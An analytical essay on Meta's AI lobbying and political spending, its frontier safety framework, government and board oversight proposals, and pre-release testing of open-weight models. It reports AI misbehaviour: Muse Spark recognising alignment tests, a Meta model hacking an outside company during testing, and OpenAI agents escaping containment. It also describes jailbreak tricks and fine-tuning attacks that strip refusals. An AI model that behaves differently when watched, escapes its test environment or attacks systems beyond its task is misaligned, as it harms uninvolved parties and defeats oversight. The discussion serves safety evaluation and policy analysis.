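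Lawmakers had introduced two bills in 2025 that dealt more directly with outside checks on AI. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Meta's three-part platform does not address audits, certification or testing.

It does mention children, which Meta had an obvious reason to do in August 2025. Reuters had just revealed an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Meta removed those passages when Reuters asked about them, but Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. California legislators were also considering SB 243, which set safety rules for companion chatbots, and AB 1064, which would have kept many such chatbots away from children. Newsom signed SB 243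 and vetoed AB 1064 that October.

Pressure on Meta over children's safety grew in 2026. By September, it had agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by several states that its apps endanger children, about 850 times what it had put into its California committee. The Legislature had also passed a bill to stop social media companies from using addictive features to attract children, along with measures on AI and data centres. All of this legislation could affect products or buildings that Meta already had. A rule about evaluating frontier models would have affected a much smaller part of its business.

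Data centres may have been another motive. The Daily Beast says Meta's committees were particularly active in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on data centres. McCuan thought the whole industry was trying to pre-empt growing public scepticism of both AI and data centres.

Meta most likely wanted a Legislature that was friendlier to it on many subjects, and legislation on children's safety and chatbots probably mattered more to it than legislation on model evaluation. This is an inference from what Meta stood to lose, and it could be wrong. California was considering more than 50 AI bills, and a company worried about any ten of them would have had the same reason to set up a committee.

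A committee's choices do not always match its donor's policies, either. Larsen said in October 2026 that he wanted California to stop all new data centres until it regulated AI more. Grow California still spent millions against Elward, who also favoured a halt.

Meta's spending in New York was more closely tied to rules for frontier models. In late 2025, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were concentrating their lobbying there on bills such as the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The version legislators had passed would have required large developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests and banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. So Meta spent money trying to influence a bill that could have stopped a release. But this was lobbying, not election spending,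 and the amount spent does not show what changes Meta asked for.

The clearest case of election money being used against a supporter of such rules is that of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, though it did not involve Meta's California committee. Bores lost a 2026 primary for the US House after heavy spending by the tech industry, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Leading the Future had publicly targeted him because of his work on AI regulation.

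### Did the spending change any votes?

It is too early to know how the new legislators will vote. Eight of the nine tech-backed Democrats who won in November are new to the Legislature, according to KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026). They take office on 7 December 2026. A few have promised to impose guardrails on AI, but the reporter Kate Wolffe told KALW that their records and alliances suggest more sympathy for the industry.

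Even their votes will be hard to interpret. If Sakakihara opposes a bill on model evaluation next year, Meta's money may have influenced him, or Meta may have supported him because he already held that view. In the second case, the spending could still have affected the vote by helping to put an opponent of the bill in the Senate, but only if he would have lost without it.

A fairer comparison would be between the votes of legislators from similar districts, some with Meta's support and some without, on the same bill. But only five candidates received the committee's $2.6 million, so the result would be suggestive at best. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at UC Riverside, told the Los Angeles Times that "one billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes." He expects donations to be a large influence on the new members but not the only one, because they also have to satisfy their districts.

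Political money can also influence legislators who never receive any. Catherine Bracy, who leads TechEquity, a non-profit that favours regulating AI, told CalMatters that a large fund has a "chilling effect" on legislators because they worry that a company might use it against them at a future election. If she is right, the $19.7 million that Meta's committee had not spent by the end of 2025 could have been more useful to the company than the few million it spent later.

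Bracy's theory is plausible but hard to test. A frightened legislator might never introduce a bill, or might agree to drop a clause from one, and neither decision would appear in a voting record. Such pressure could explain why the audit requirement was dropped from SB 53, but so could ordinary lobbying or a nervous governor. The Legislature still passed SB 53 in September 2025, only weeks after Meta announced plans to spend heavily on the next elections.

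## What does Meta accept in place of a legal requirement?

Meta tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release and publishes long reports on the results. In 2026 it also promised to give its board of directors a role in release decisions, and Zuckerberg proposed that AI companies share unfinished models with the government. A voluntary test can be as thorough as a compulsory one, but the two differ in who picks the tester, who sees the results, and whether anyone outside Meta's management can hold a model back.

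### Meta's own framework

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025 and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, a day before launching Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. It applies to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and to smaller models that are likely to be unusually capable in one of those areas.

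Meta's staff first work out how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help, sometimes with advice from outside experts. They then test whether the model would materially help someone do this, usually before adding any safeguards. For hacking, they begin with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single weakly defended machine. A model that solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, moves on to harder ones. Until those harder tests are done, Meta treats the model as high-risk and does not release it. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it can break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

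The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to the chief AI officer, set the model's risk level. Once staff have added safeguards and assessed the remaining risk, either officer can approve the release, ask for more tests or demand stronger safeguards, though another passage calls for the chief AI officer's own approval. Meta's managers therefore decide whether a bad result stops a release.

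The framework's change log shows how Meta has revised the action attached to each risk level:

| Risk level before safeguards | Action in the 2025 version | Action in the 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", which is partly right. In 2025 the main test for the two higher levels was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now the model only has to be a material factor, so more models should reach those levels. But a model that reaches them can still go ahead if Meta decides that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

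On 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high-risk level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after judging that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. The 2025 label for a high-risk model was "Do not release", although Muse Spark 1.1 might not have counted as high-risk under the 2025 test.

Meta decides how good its safeguards have to be, and no outsider has to agree. As one example of an acceptable result, it gives scores on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses questions that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the tester uses known tricks to get around its refusals, so it could answer more than half of those disguised questions unsafely and still pass. Many of those answers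 would be of little use to an attacker, and Meta may raise the bar for more dangerous models. Still, 40% is a low pass mark for a safeguard that is supposed to turn a high-risk model into a moderate-risk one.

Meta commits to more on publication. It has promised to publish a "preparedness report" on each frontier release, with the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for the decision and the access it gave to evaluators. It can remove trade secrets, and it has to publish the report only "in a timely manner", which need not mean before the release. It must also update the report if the model is involved in a major incident, or if it publishes the weights of a previously closed model. Besides the report on version 1.1, Meta has published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that runs several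 copies of the model together on hard problems. Meta found the same risk levels for Muse Spark and the Contemplating version.

The framework is no longer entirely voluntary, because breaking it could violate California's SB 53 if that law covers a Meta model. Several of the April additions resemble duties in SB 53, including the reports on new models and the protection for employees who raise concerns. The law probably influenced them, although Meta does not give it as the reason. But Meta still writes the framework and can change it, as it did when it removed "Do not release".

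### Outside tests of the Muse models

Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate", and its own staff decide when that is. The framework does not guarantee any outsider access to a model before release.

Before launching Muse Spark, the first Muse model, Meta's own scientists ran at least one test designed by outsiders. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company Scale AI built the test, PropensityBench, which puts a model into complex, high-stakes situations, according to University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Using an outside test makes it harder for a company to choose easy questions, but this was not external evaluation, because Meta ran the test and interpreted the answers.

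Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested Muse Spark, according to Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, a secondary account of the launch. Apollo found that the model often recognised when its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, was being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use, and Meta's framework treats that possibility as a loss-of-control risk. Apollo's result therefore gave Meta a reason to trust its other results less. It did not mean that Muse Spark was deceiving anyone, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

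Outsiders can test an unreleased closed model only if its developer gives them access. Meta can therefore choose an evaluator it likes, or none, and it doesn't have to use the same one again. Apollo could report an unfavorable result, but the framework gave it no power to delay the launch.

### What the board can do

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on the future of AI published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that the greatest danger is one company, government or AI system gaining too much power, and that the best protection is to give everybody access to advanced AI. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing.

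He partly applied the same reasoning to himself, writing that it would not be in anyone's interest for him to be the "sole decision-maker" on how Meta deploys superintelligence, his term for AI beyond human ability. The company's independent board of directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. In April the framework had given the board only general oversight of products and compliance.

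This is an improvement if it works as described. A director who has approved a rule against releasing a certain kind of model can ask why the company is about to release one, and directors have legal duties to the company that a safety committee of employees does not. Managers would also find it harder to loosen the criteria a week before a launch.

But the directors would rely on results from Meta's staff, or from outsiders the staff had chosen, unless they hired their own evaluators. Zuckerberg did not promise to publish the board's findings or write that the board could block a release that failed the criteria. The "reviewing" could also take place after the launch. He acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Because he controls the shareholder vote, he can replace directors who disagree with him.

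Zuckerberg urged other AI companies to adopt similar structures and said an industry-wide version of the process would be helpful. Within days he was discussing a different kind of industry-wide body with President Trump.

### The unsigned agreement with the government

Testing by CAISI is the main voluntary arrangement in which Meta would not choose the evaluator. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, has agreements with developers that allow it to have models evaluated before and after public release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta was not taking part, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab now was.

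As long as Meta published its leading models, CAISI could at least download them after release. But Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, so CAISI could not download it, which made an agreement more important.

The executive order of 2 June proposed a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Officials then pressed Meta by email to submit its models, the New York Times reported on 23 June. Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, replied that the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon, according to Engadget. A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed to the Times only that CAISI discusses voluntary agreements with companies, Quartz (2026) reports.

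Brennan's statement expressed a hope, although some people read it as an announcement that Meta would sign. No signed agreement had become public by early December 2026. Meta may have let the government see a model without announcing it, and may have had reasonable objections to particular terms. But by then the company had spent more than five months on an agreement that its main competitors had already accepted.

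The administration also missed its own 1 August deadline for the wider framework, according to TechCentral.ie. On 4 August, Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies in Washington to go through the latest draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only companies that might take part would know the details.

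That secrecy weakens the arrangement even for companies that join. The government could safely publish the rules on which models qualify, how long a review lasts and what happens after a worrying result, even though it might need to keep a test question about nerve agents secret. Without those rules, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

### Checkpoints instead of a review period

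In his essay, published six days after the Washington meeting, Zuckerberg argued against "a rigid process and review timeline that is followed in all cases". He proposed that companies give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and lend technical staff to help officials find and repair weaknesses in critical systems.

Suppose a company spends four months training a model that becomes very good at finding flaws in software. Under a 30-day review, officials first see the model when it is finished, and have a month to test it and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. If they saw checkpoints during training, they might notice its growing ability after two months and begin repairs then. The company could still release the model on schedule. This is a good proposal for defending against cyberattacks, and in one respect it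 goes further than the June order, because companies would have to hand over unfinished models.

Testing an early checkpoint can't replace testing the finished model, however. More training may add abilities, and so may the tools a company connects to the model before launch. The safeguards may not exist yet, so nobody can test them. Meta itself typically repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training. The obvious solution is to test early checkpoints and then run a short final check focused on whatever has changed.

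The proposal is also weaker for biological risks. Engineers can fix a flaw in a bank's software before the public gets a model that could exploit it, but nobody can fix the weaknesses of the human immune system in two months. Zuckerberg proposed controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of new treatments and changing strategy if harmful examples emerge. He argued that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. That is some reassurance about motives, but not many people have had the skill, and a model might increase their number.

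Checkpoints also wouldn't give the government any say over the release. Zuckerberg described the aim as strengthening national security "without restricting or delaying" people's access to advanced models. Officials could use what they learned to prepare for a dangerous model, but they would have to persuade the company to hold it back.

### The call about an industry regulator

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a different proposal in July, which called for an industry-backed standards organisation to deal with cybersecurity and other dangers from advanced AI. He presented the idea to White House staff over the summer. In mid-August, according to Mint, officials briefed Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on a version modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

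The new body would examine advanced models and assess their risks before general release. It would have a bigger role than FINRA, the body it is modeled on, which does little vetting of particular investments before they go on sale. The companies it oversaw would pay for it, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The other option under discussion was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

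Zuckerberg and Trump discussed the plan by phone in the week of 17 August. Politico's Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet revealed the call on 3 September and cited two accounts of it. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg had objected to the concept. Another person briefed on the call said he had not asked Trump to reverse the policy but had urged him to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Trump made the call according to Mint's summary, but Zuckerberg made it according to Constantin's headline.

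The two accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted are compatible, since he could have told Trump that the body was a bad idea and then asked for sympathetic appointees in case it went ahead. Both sources were anonymous, and either could have had a reason to make him look more or less obstructive. If the second account is complete, Zuckerberg was willing to tolerate an outside body that tested models, provided its leaders were unlikely to be strict.

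He also had a reasonable objection to a body of this kind. Companies that pay for a regulator may control it, and the largest can best afford the staff to sit on its committees. They could write standards that suited their own models and burdened their competitors. Someone who fears concentrated power might reasonably dislike that. But this is an argument for public funding and independent appointments, and asking for appointees who favor light regulation would do nothing to prevent companies from controlling the regulator.

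Constantin places the call in a series of episodes in which officials proposed a binding review, companies talked to them, and officials ended up with a voluntary one. The pattern suggests that the companies may have influenced the outcome, but the administration disliked regulation before the call, and the FINRA-style plan was still under consideration when the call became public.

### What would a month's delay cost?

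Zuckerberg's main argument against a fixed review is that it would help China. In his essay he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He reasons that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months and customers want the best model available, so even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. He also thinks losing the lead in AI would almost certainly harm national security more than any specific problem along the way.

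By his figures, if American companies were two months ahead and every release waited 30 days, their public models would be only one month ahead. Businesses choosing a model to build on might pick a Chinese one in the meantime and stay with it.

A 30-day review of every model would delay each release by a month, but the delays would not add up, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one. The government could use each model during the review, so national security agencies would lose less than customers would.

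The point about copying also weakens his argument. Foreign companies can study a released model and train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation, which he defends in the same essay. Publishing the weights makes copying even easier. If Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American releases, delaying a release slows them too. They also make progress of their own, so a delay would still let them gain ground, but less than if they learned nothing from American releases.

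Zuckerberg conceded some of this when he wrote that American companies may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that in those cases taking more time to deal with new risks may lead to safer solutions. He therefore thinks that some delays are worthwhile, but that the government should not impose the same delay on every model.

In his 15 September 2026 post against an industry-wide slowdown, Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of its own Muse agent. That delay lasted several months, longer than the month-long delay he had warned against.

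His best reply, which answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, is that the two delays are different in kind. Meta needed time to fix specific problems it had found in one product, and its competitors could release theirs meanwhile, so America's position did not suffer. A compulsory review would delay every American company, including those with nothing to fix.

The argument is weaker against the review on offer, which was voluntary, could be shorter than 30 days and covered only some models. A binding rule could also let a review end early if a model showed no worrying capabilities. And if a delay of several months was justified once Meta knew about a problem, a few weeks spent looking for problems could be justified too, since a company won't find a reason to wait if it doesn't look or looks only where it expects to find nothing.

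### Liability as an incentive

In the September post, Zuckerberg also said that legal liability is one of the incentives companies already have to make their systems safe. But liability for other people's misuse was one of Meta's main complaints about SB 1047.

Meta could fairly answer that it objected to a particular kind of liability. Under ordinary law, someone who is harmed generally has to prove that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. SB 1047 would have added special duties, large penalties tied to the cost of training, and responsibility for some copies of a model that other people had modified. A company can accept ordinary liability and oppose these additions without contradicting itself.

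The final version of SB 1047 was closer to ordinary law than this reply suggests, because it required developers to take reasonable care. A larger problem is that ordinary liability is least reliable in the cases that pre-release evaluation is meant to prevent. If a terrorist uses a modified model, a court may decide that the terrorist alone is responsible. A disaster could cost more than even Meta could pay, and beyond that point further damage would cost the company nothing. Victims would also need evidence of what the company knew before release, which is hard to get if no law required testing or record-keeping.

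Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with several states over children's safety would make any board more careful, and it supports Zuckerberg's view that liability matters. But the states sued over products Meta had already released. Liability and pre-release evaluation work well together because test records help a court decide whether the company was careful. If Zuckerberg wants liability instead of testing rules, he needs to explain who would pay for harm done with a copy of a Meta model that a stranger has modified.

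### The model that attacked another company

A few days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, a Meta model hacked another company during testing. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) drew attention to the timing. Meta disclosed the incident the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted similar accidents with their own models.

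The incident is a good argument for realistic tests. A written exam can show that a model knows how to break into a computer, but not whether it will attack a system outside the exercise. To learn that, evaluators have to give the model tools and a task and watch what it does. It is better to find out before millions of people have the same tools.

It is also a warning about how such tests can go wrong. Evaluators may have switched off the model's refusals, so if the practice network has an unnoticed internet connection, the model can attack a company that never agreed to take part. A rule requiring external evaluation would send models like this to more organisations, some with weaker security than Meta's. Those organisations could also leak the weights or have them stolen.

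These dangers call for standards for evaluators, including isolated networks, a monitor who can stop the test, and a duty to notify any victim immediately. An inexperienced firm should not receive an unprotected frontier model just because a law requires the developer to hire an outside evaluator. But keeping the tests in-house would not avoid the problem, since OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing. Outside checks might even catch a badly isolated network that the developer's staff had stopped noticing.

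Meta's framework was not well suited to this kind of accident. Under it, Meta tests a model's hacking ability and whether the model can evade or disable the systems monitoring it. But the framework lists losing the ability to contain an AI system among the dangers that need more research before Meta can assess them rigorously, so escaping from a test does not by itself put a model at a particular risk level.

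### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Meta joined Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business in signing a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it.

Much of it resembles what Zuckerberg recommended in his August essay, when he asked other companies to give their boards a similar role. The main difference is the auditor, which he had not proposed. Accepting one was a real concession for Meta, because it had opposed SB 1047, which included yearly audits.

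On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that closely describes the summer's accidents. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

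The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for their financial accounts. But a financial auditor works to public standards and can lose its licence for approving false accounts. An AI auditor would have less to lose by being lenient, since each company is setting up its own controls. The White House's statement of the dates did not commit the companies to publishing the auditors' findings or to postponing a release if an auditor objects.

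It also left the auditor's job unclear. The White House said only that the team and the auditor would "monitor model safety". That could mean testing Meta's next model, or only checking the company's paperwork against its own rules, including the 40% pass mark.

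## Does publishing the weights make a test before release less useful or more necessary?

Meta's 40% pass mark is based on how often a model resists tricks designed to get around its refusals. It is a poor guide to what people could do with a downloaded copy, because they can alter the model until it stops refusing. This might make a test before release seem pointless, since nobody knows how others will change the model. It could equally make the test more necessary, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

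### What a developer gives up

A company can't recall weights it has published. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), four services were offering the weights for download on the day of release, 15 October. Deleting the weights from all four would not have removed the copies people already had.

The company also can't monitor users or end their access. Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a person planning an attack can avoid the hosting services that might filter requests or close an account.

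It also can't rely on the model's trained refusals, the main safeguard left in a downloaded copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the institute's evaluators when they tested two leading Chinese open models in 2026.

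All this matters only if the model can do something dangerous. Many models can't, but a developer has to test its model to find out.

### One model with two results

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about the hardest steps in making a biological weapon and counts the useful answers. Specialists get 50 right, so the evaluator treats a score of 50 or more as dangerous. All scores in this example are invented.

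| What the evaluator tests | Useful answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The company's website, with ordinary requests | 2 |
| The company's website, with known tricks | 12 |
| A downloaded copy without its refusals | 44 |
| A downloaded copy without its refusals, further trained in biology | 58 |
| The best model already available for download, modified in the same way | 54 |

The model scores 12 and passes easily when offered through a website, but the same weights score 58 and fail when offered as a download.

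If someone discovers a new trick that raises the website's score to 55, the company can block it and bring the score back down. But nobody can lower the downloaded copy's score again once someone finds a better way to train it and raises its score to 65. An evaluator should therefore want a wider margin below the danger line for an open model than for a closed one.

A worst-case test can also help the developer. If the modified copy had scored only 15, the company could have published the model with weak refusals or none, because the model could have given little dangerous help even without them. That result would be more reassuring than an excellent refusal score, which no longer applies once someone removes the refusals.

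A recent test of a closed model shows how much an evaluator can reasonably rely on safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its outer filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so one layer had covered a weakness in another. If OpenAI had planned to publish the weights, neither layer would have offered much protection, and SecureBio's results from a version with no biological safeguards would have mattered more.

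The same problem applies to Meta's own models. When Meta judged in April that Muse Spark was safe enough to release, it was relying on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The deployed system refused 98% of the questions in BioTIER, but Meta also relied on detecting persistent misuse and monitoring possible attackers over time, and it can do neither for a downloaded copy.

Six months later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta said that it had given this version additional safety training because open weights raise particular concerns, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. Additional training to refuse is a sensible precaution against casual misuse, but a skilled downloader may be able to undo it. The release is much easier to defend if a copy stayed below Meta's thresholds even after someone had tried to make it dangerous. The announcement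 doesn't mention such a test. Meta put detailed results in the model's documentation and promised a full evaluation report. The most useful result in that report would be the score of a modified copy.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, citing Meta's Llama 3 paper as one example. These refusal rates measure how the model behaves before an attacker modifies it.

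The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made copies of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained them further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's best methods. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified copy could reach its "High" risk level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

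On one of the biology tests, which had long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the modified copy beat them. Testing only the released version would have shown that it refused such questions, but not how much it knew.

The other results were more reassuring. The modified copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

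The team gave the model extra training on 264 practice hacking challenges, but its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified copies had not reached the High level, and the company published the weights.

This is the best available answer to the claim that developers can't test an open model sensibly. OpenAI could also afford it, since $1 million is at most 1% of the training cost of any model that SB 1047 would have covered. But OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and did most of the assessment itself. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data was small and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might do better. On the other hand, they did not modify the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative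 to them than it was.

The hacking results have dated quickly. In 2025 the team found that every model it had evaluated was well below the High level for hacking. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. OpenAI's method is still useful, but the next open model may be better at hacking than gpt-oss was.

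### Can a safeguard survive the download?

If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker can't recover it just by removing refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that had joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in criticising SB 1047.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents, many of them presumably harmless, since it worked by keywords. Even the more elaborate version, in which a small AI model checked the flagged documents, used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

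They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model scored 50% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would score 25%. Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

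Two other results are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did no worse in biology than a similar one trained without this reduction. This filter was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result doesn't contradict that paper's findings. In October 2026, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering the training data of specialised protein models removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the removal did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

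Filtering is promising for biology, where dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would probably be harder to use against hacking, since much of the knowledge it requires also makes a model good at ordinary programming. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights. They may be right about a particular model, but they would need to attack it to find out.

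### Marginal risk

The best argument against strict testing of open models is that the danger may already be available elsewhere. It owes its developed form to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who proposed a framework for judging marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which are roughly:

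1. Specify who might cause what harm with the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to determine it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their findings don't support treating marginal risk as always close to zero, as people sometimes do.

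Their fourth step requires evidence about the new model, which a developer normally gets by testing it. So the argument from marginal risk is an objection to a pass mark that ignores what people can already download, not to testing itself. In the invented example, the modified copy scored 58 and failed, but the best existing download scored 54. Blocking the release would have denied an attacker only four points of extra ability.

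This argument works well for Muse Glimmer, a small open model that Meta released in August 2026, because stopping its release would have denied an attacker very little. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it 35 points on a combined index of general ability, compared with 36 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and 38 for Qwen3.6 27B, another Chinese model, similar in size to Glimmer. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower".

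The answer is less clear for the larger Muse models. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tasks chosen because they slow down people who want to build a weapon. The best of the three beat Muse Spark by 56.3 to 50.0 on biological threats and tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. Publishing its weights then might have added little to what open models could already do in biology, but something noticeable in chemistry. However, these scores are for Muse Spark as it stood, not for a copy that an attacker had improved.

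Marginal risk also makes a poor rule on its own, because new releases can raise the baseline. If a regulator allows any model that scores up to 5 points more than the best existing download, ten successive releases that each add 4 points would all pass, raising the best score from 54 to 94. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers of open models also consider absolute risk.

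Zuckerberg has argued that restrictions on American open models benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He has a point if a Chinese company has already published an equally dangerous model, because attackers could use that one and American businesses would lose a useful tool. His argument is much weaker if the American model would be the first that dangerous. Even a second model of equal ability can add risk, because it may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, which a comparison of test scores could miss.

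### How far behind are open models?

How far open models lag behind closed ones affects how much an open release can add to what attackers can do. Publishing a model close to the frontier gives them a great deal if the lag is years, but little that they would not soon have anyway if it is only weeks.

General measurements put the gap at four to eight months, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on outside data for this figure. AISI has made its own measurements of hacking:

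| AISI's hacking tests | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- |
| Internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| 70 short tasks, published July 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Simulated attack on a company network, published July 2026 | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the better of the two Chinese models, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The simulation also lacks the defenders who would respond to an attack on a real company. So the best open models of mid-2026 could not break into a well-protected company from start to finish, at least in these tests.

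They were much cheaper to run, though. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money, and so may not need the better model.

AISI treats the gap as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps so quickly. In a joint test with CAISI that summer, AISI found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

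These figures give some support to both sides. A rule that delayed an American open model by a year would achieve little if a Chinese one of equal ability arrived after five months. But a company that published the weights of a frontier model would give defenders no time to prepare. It could not justify the release by pointing to older Chinese weights, because those could not yet do the same things.

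### What public scrutiny can fix

Open weights benefit security because some safety research is impossible without them. AISI's transparency team relies on them for part of its work. *Deep Ignorance* published its models so that others could test the findings.

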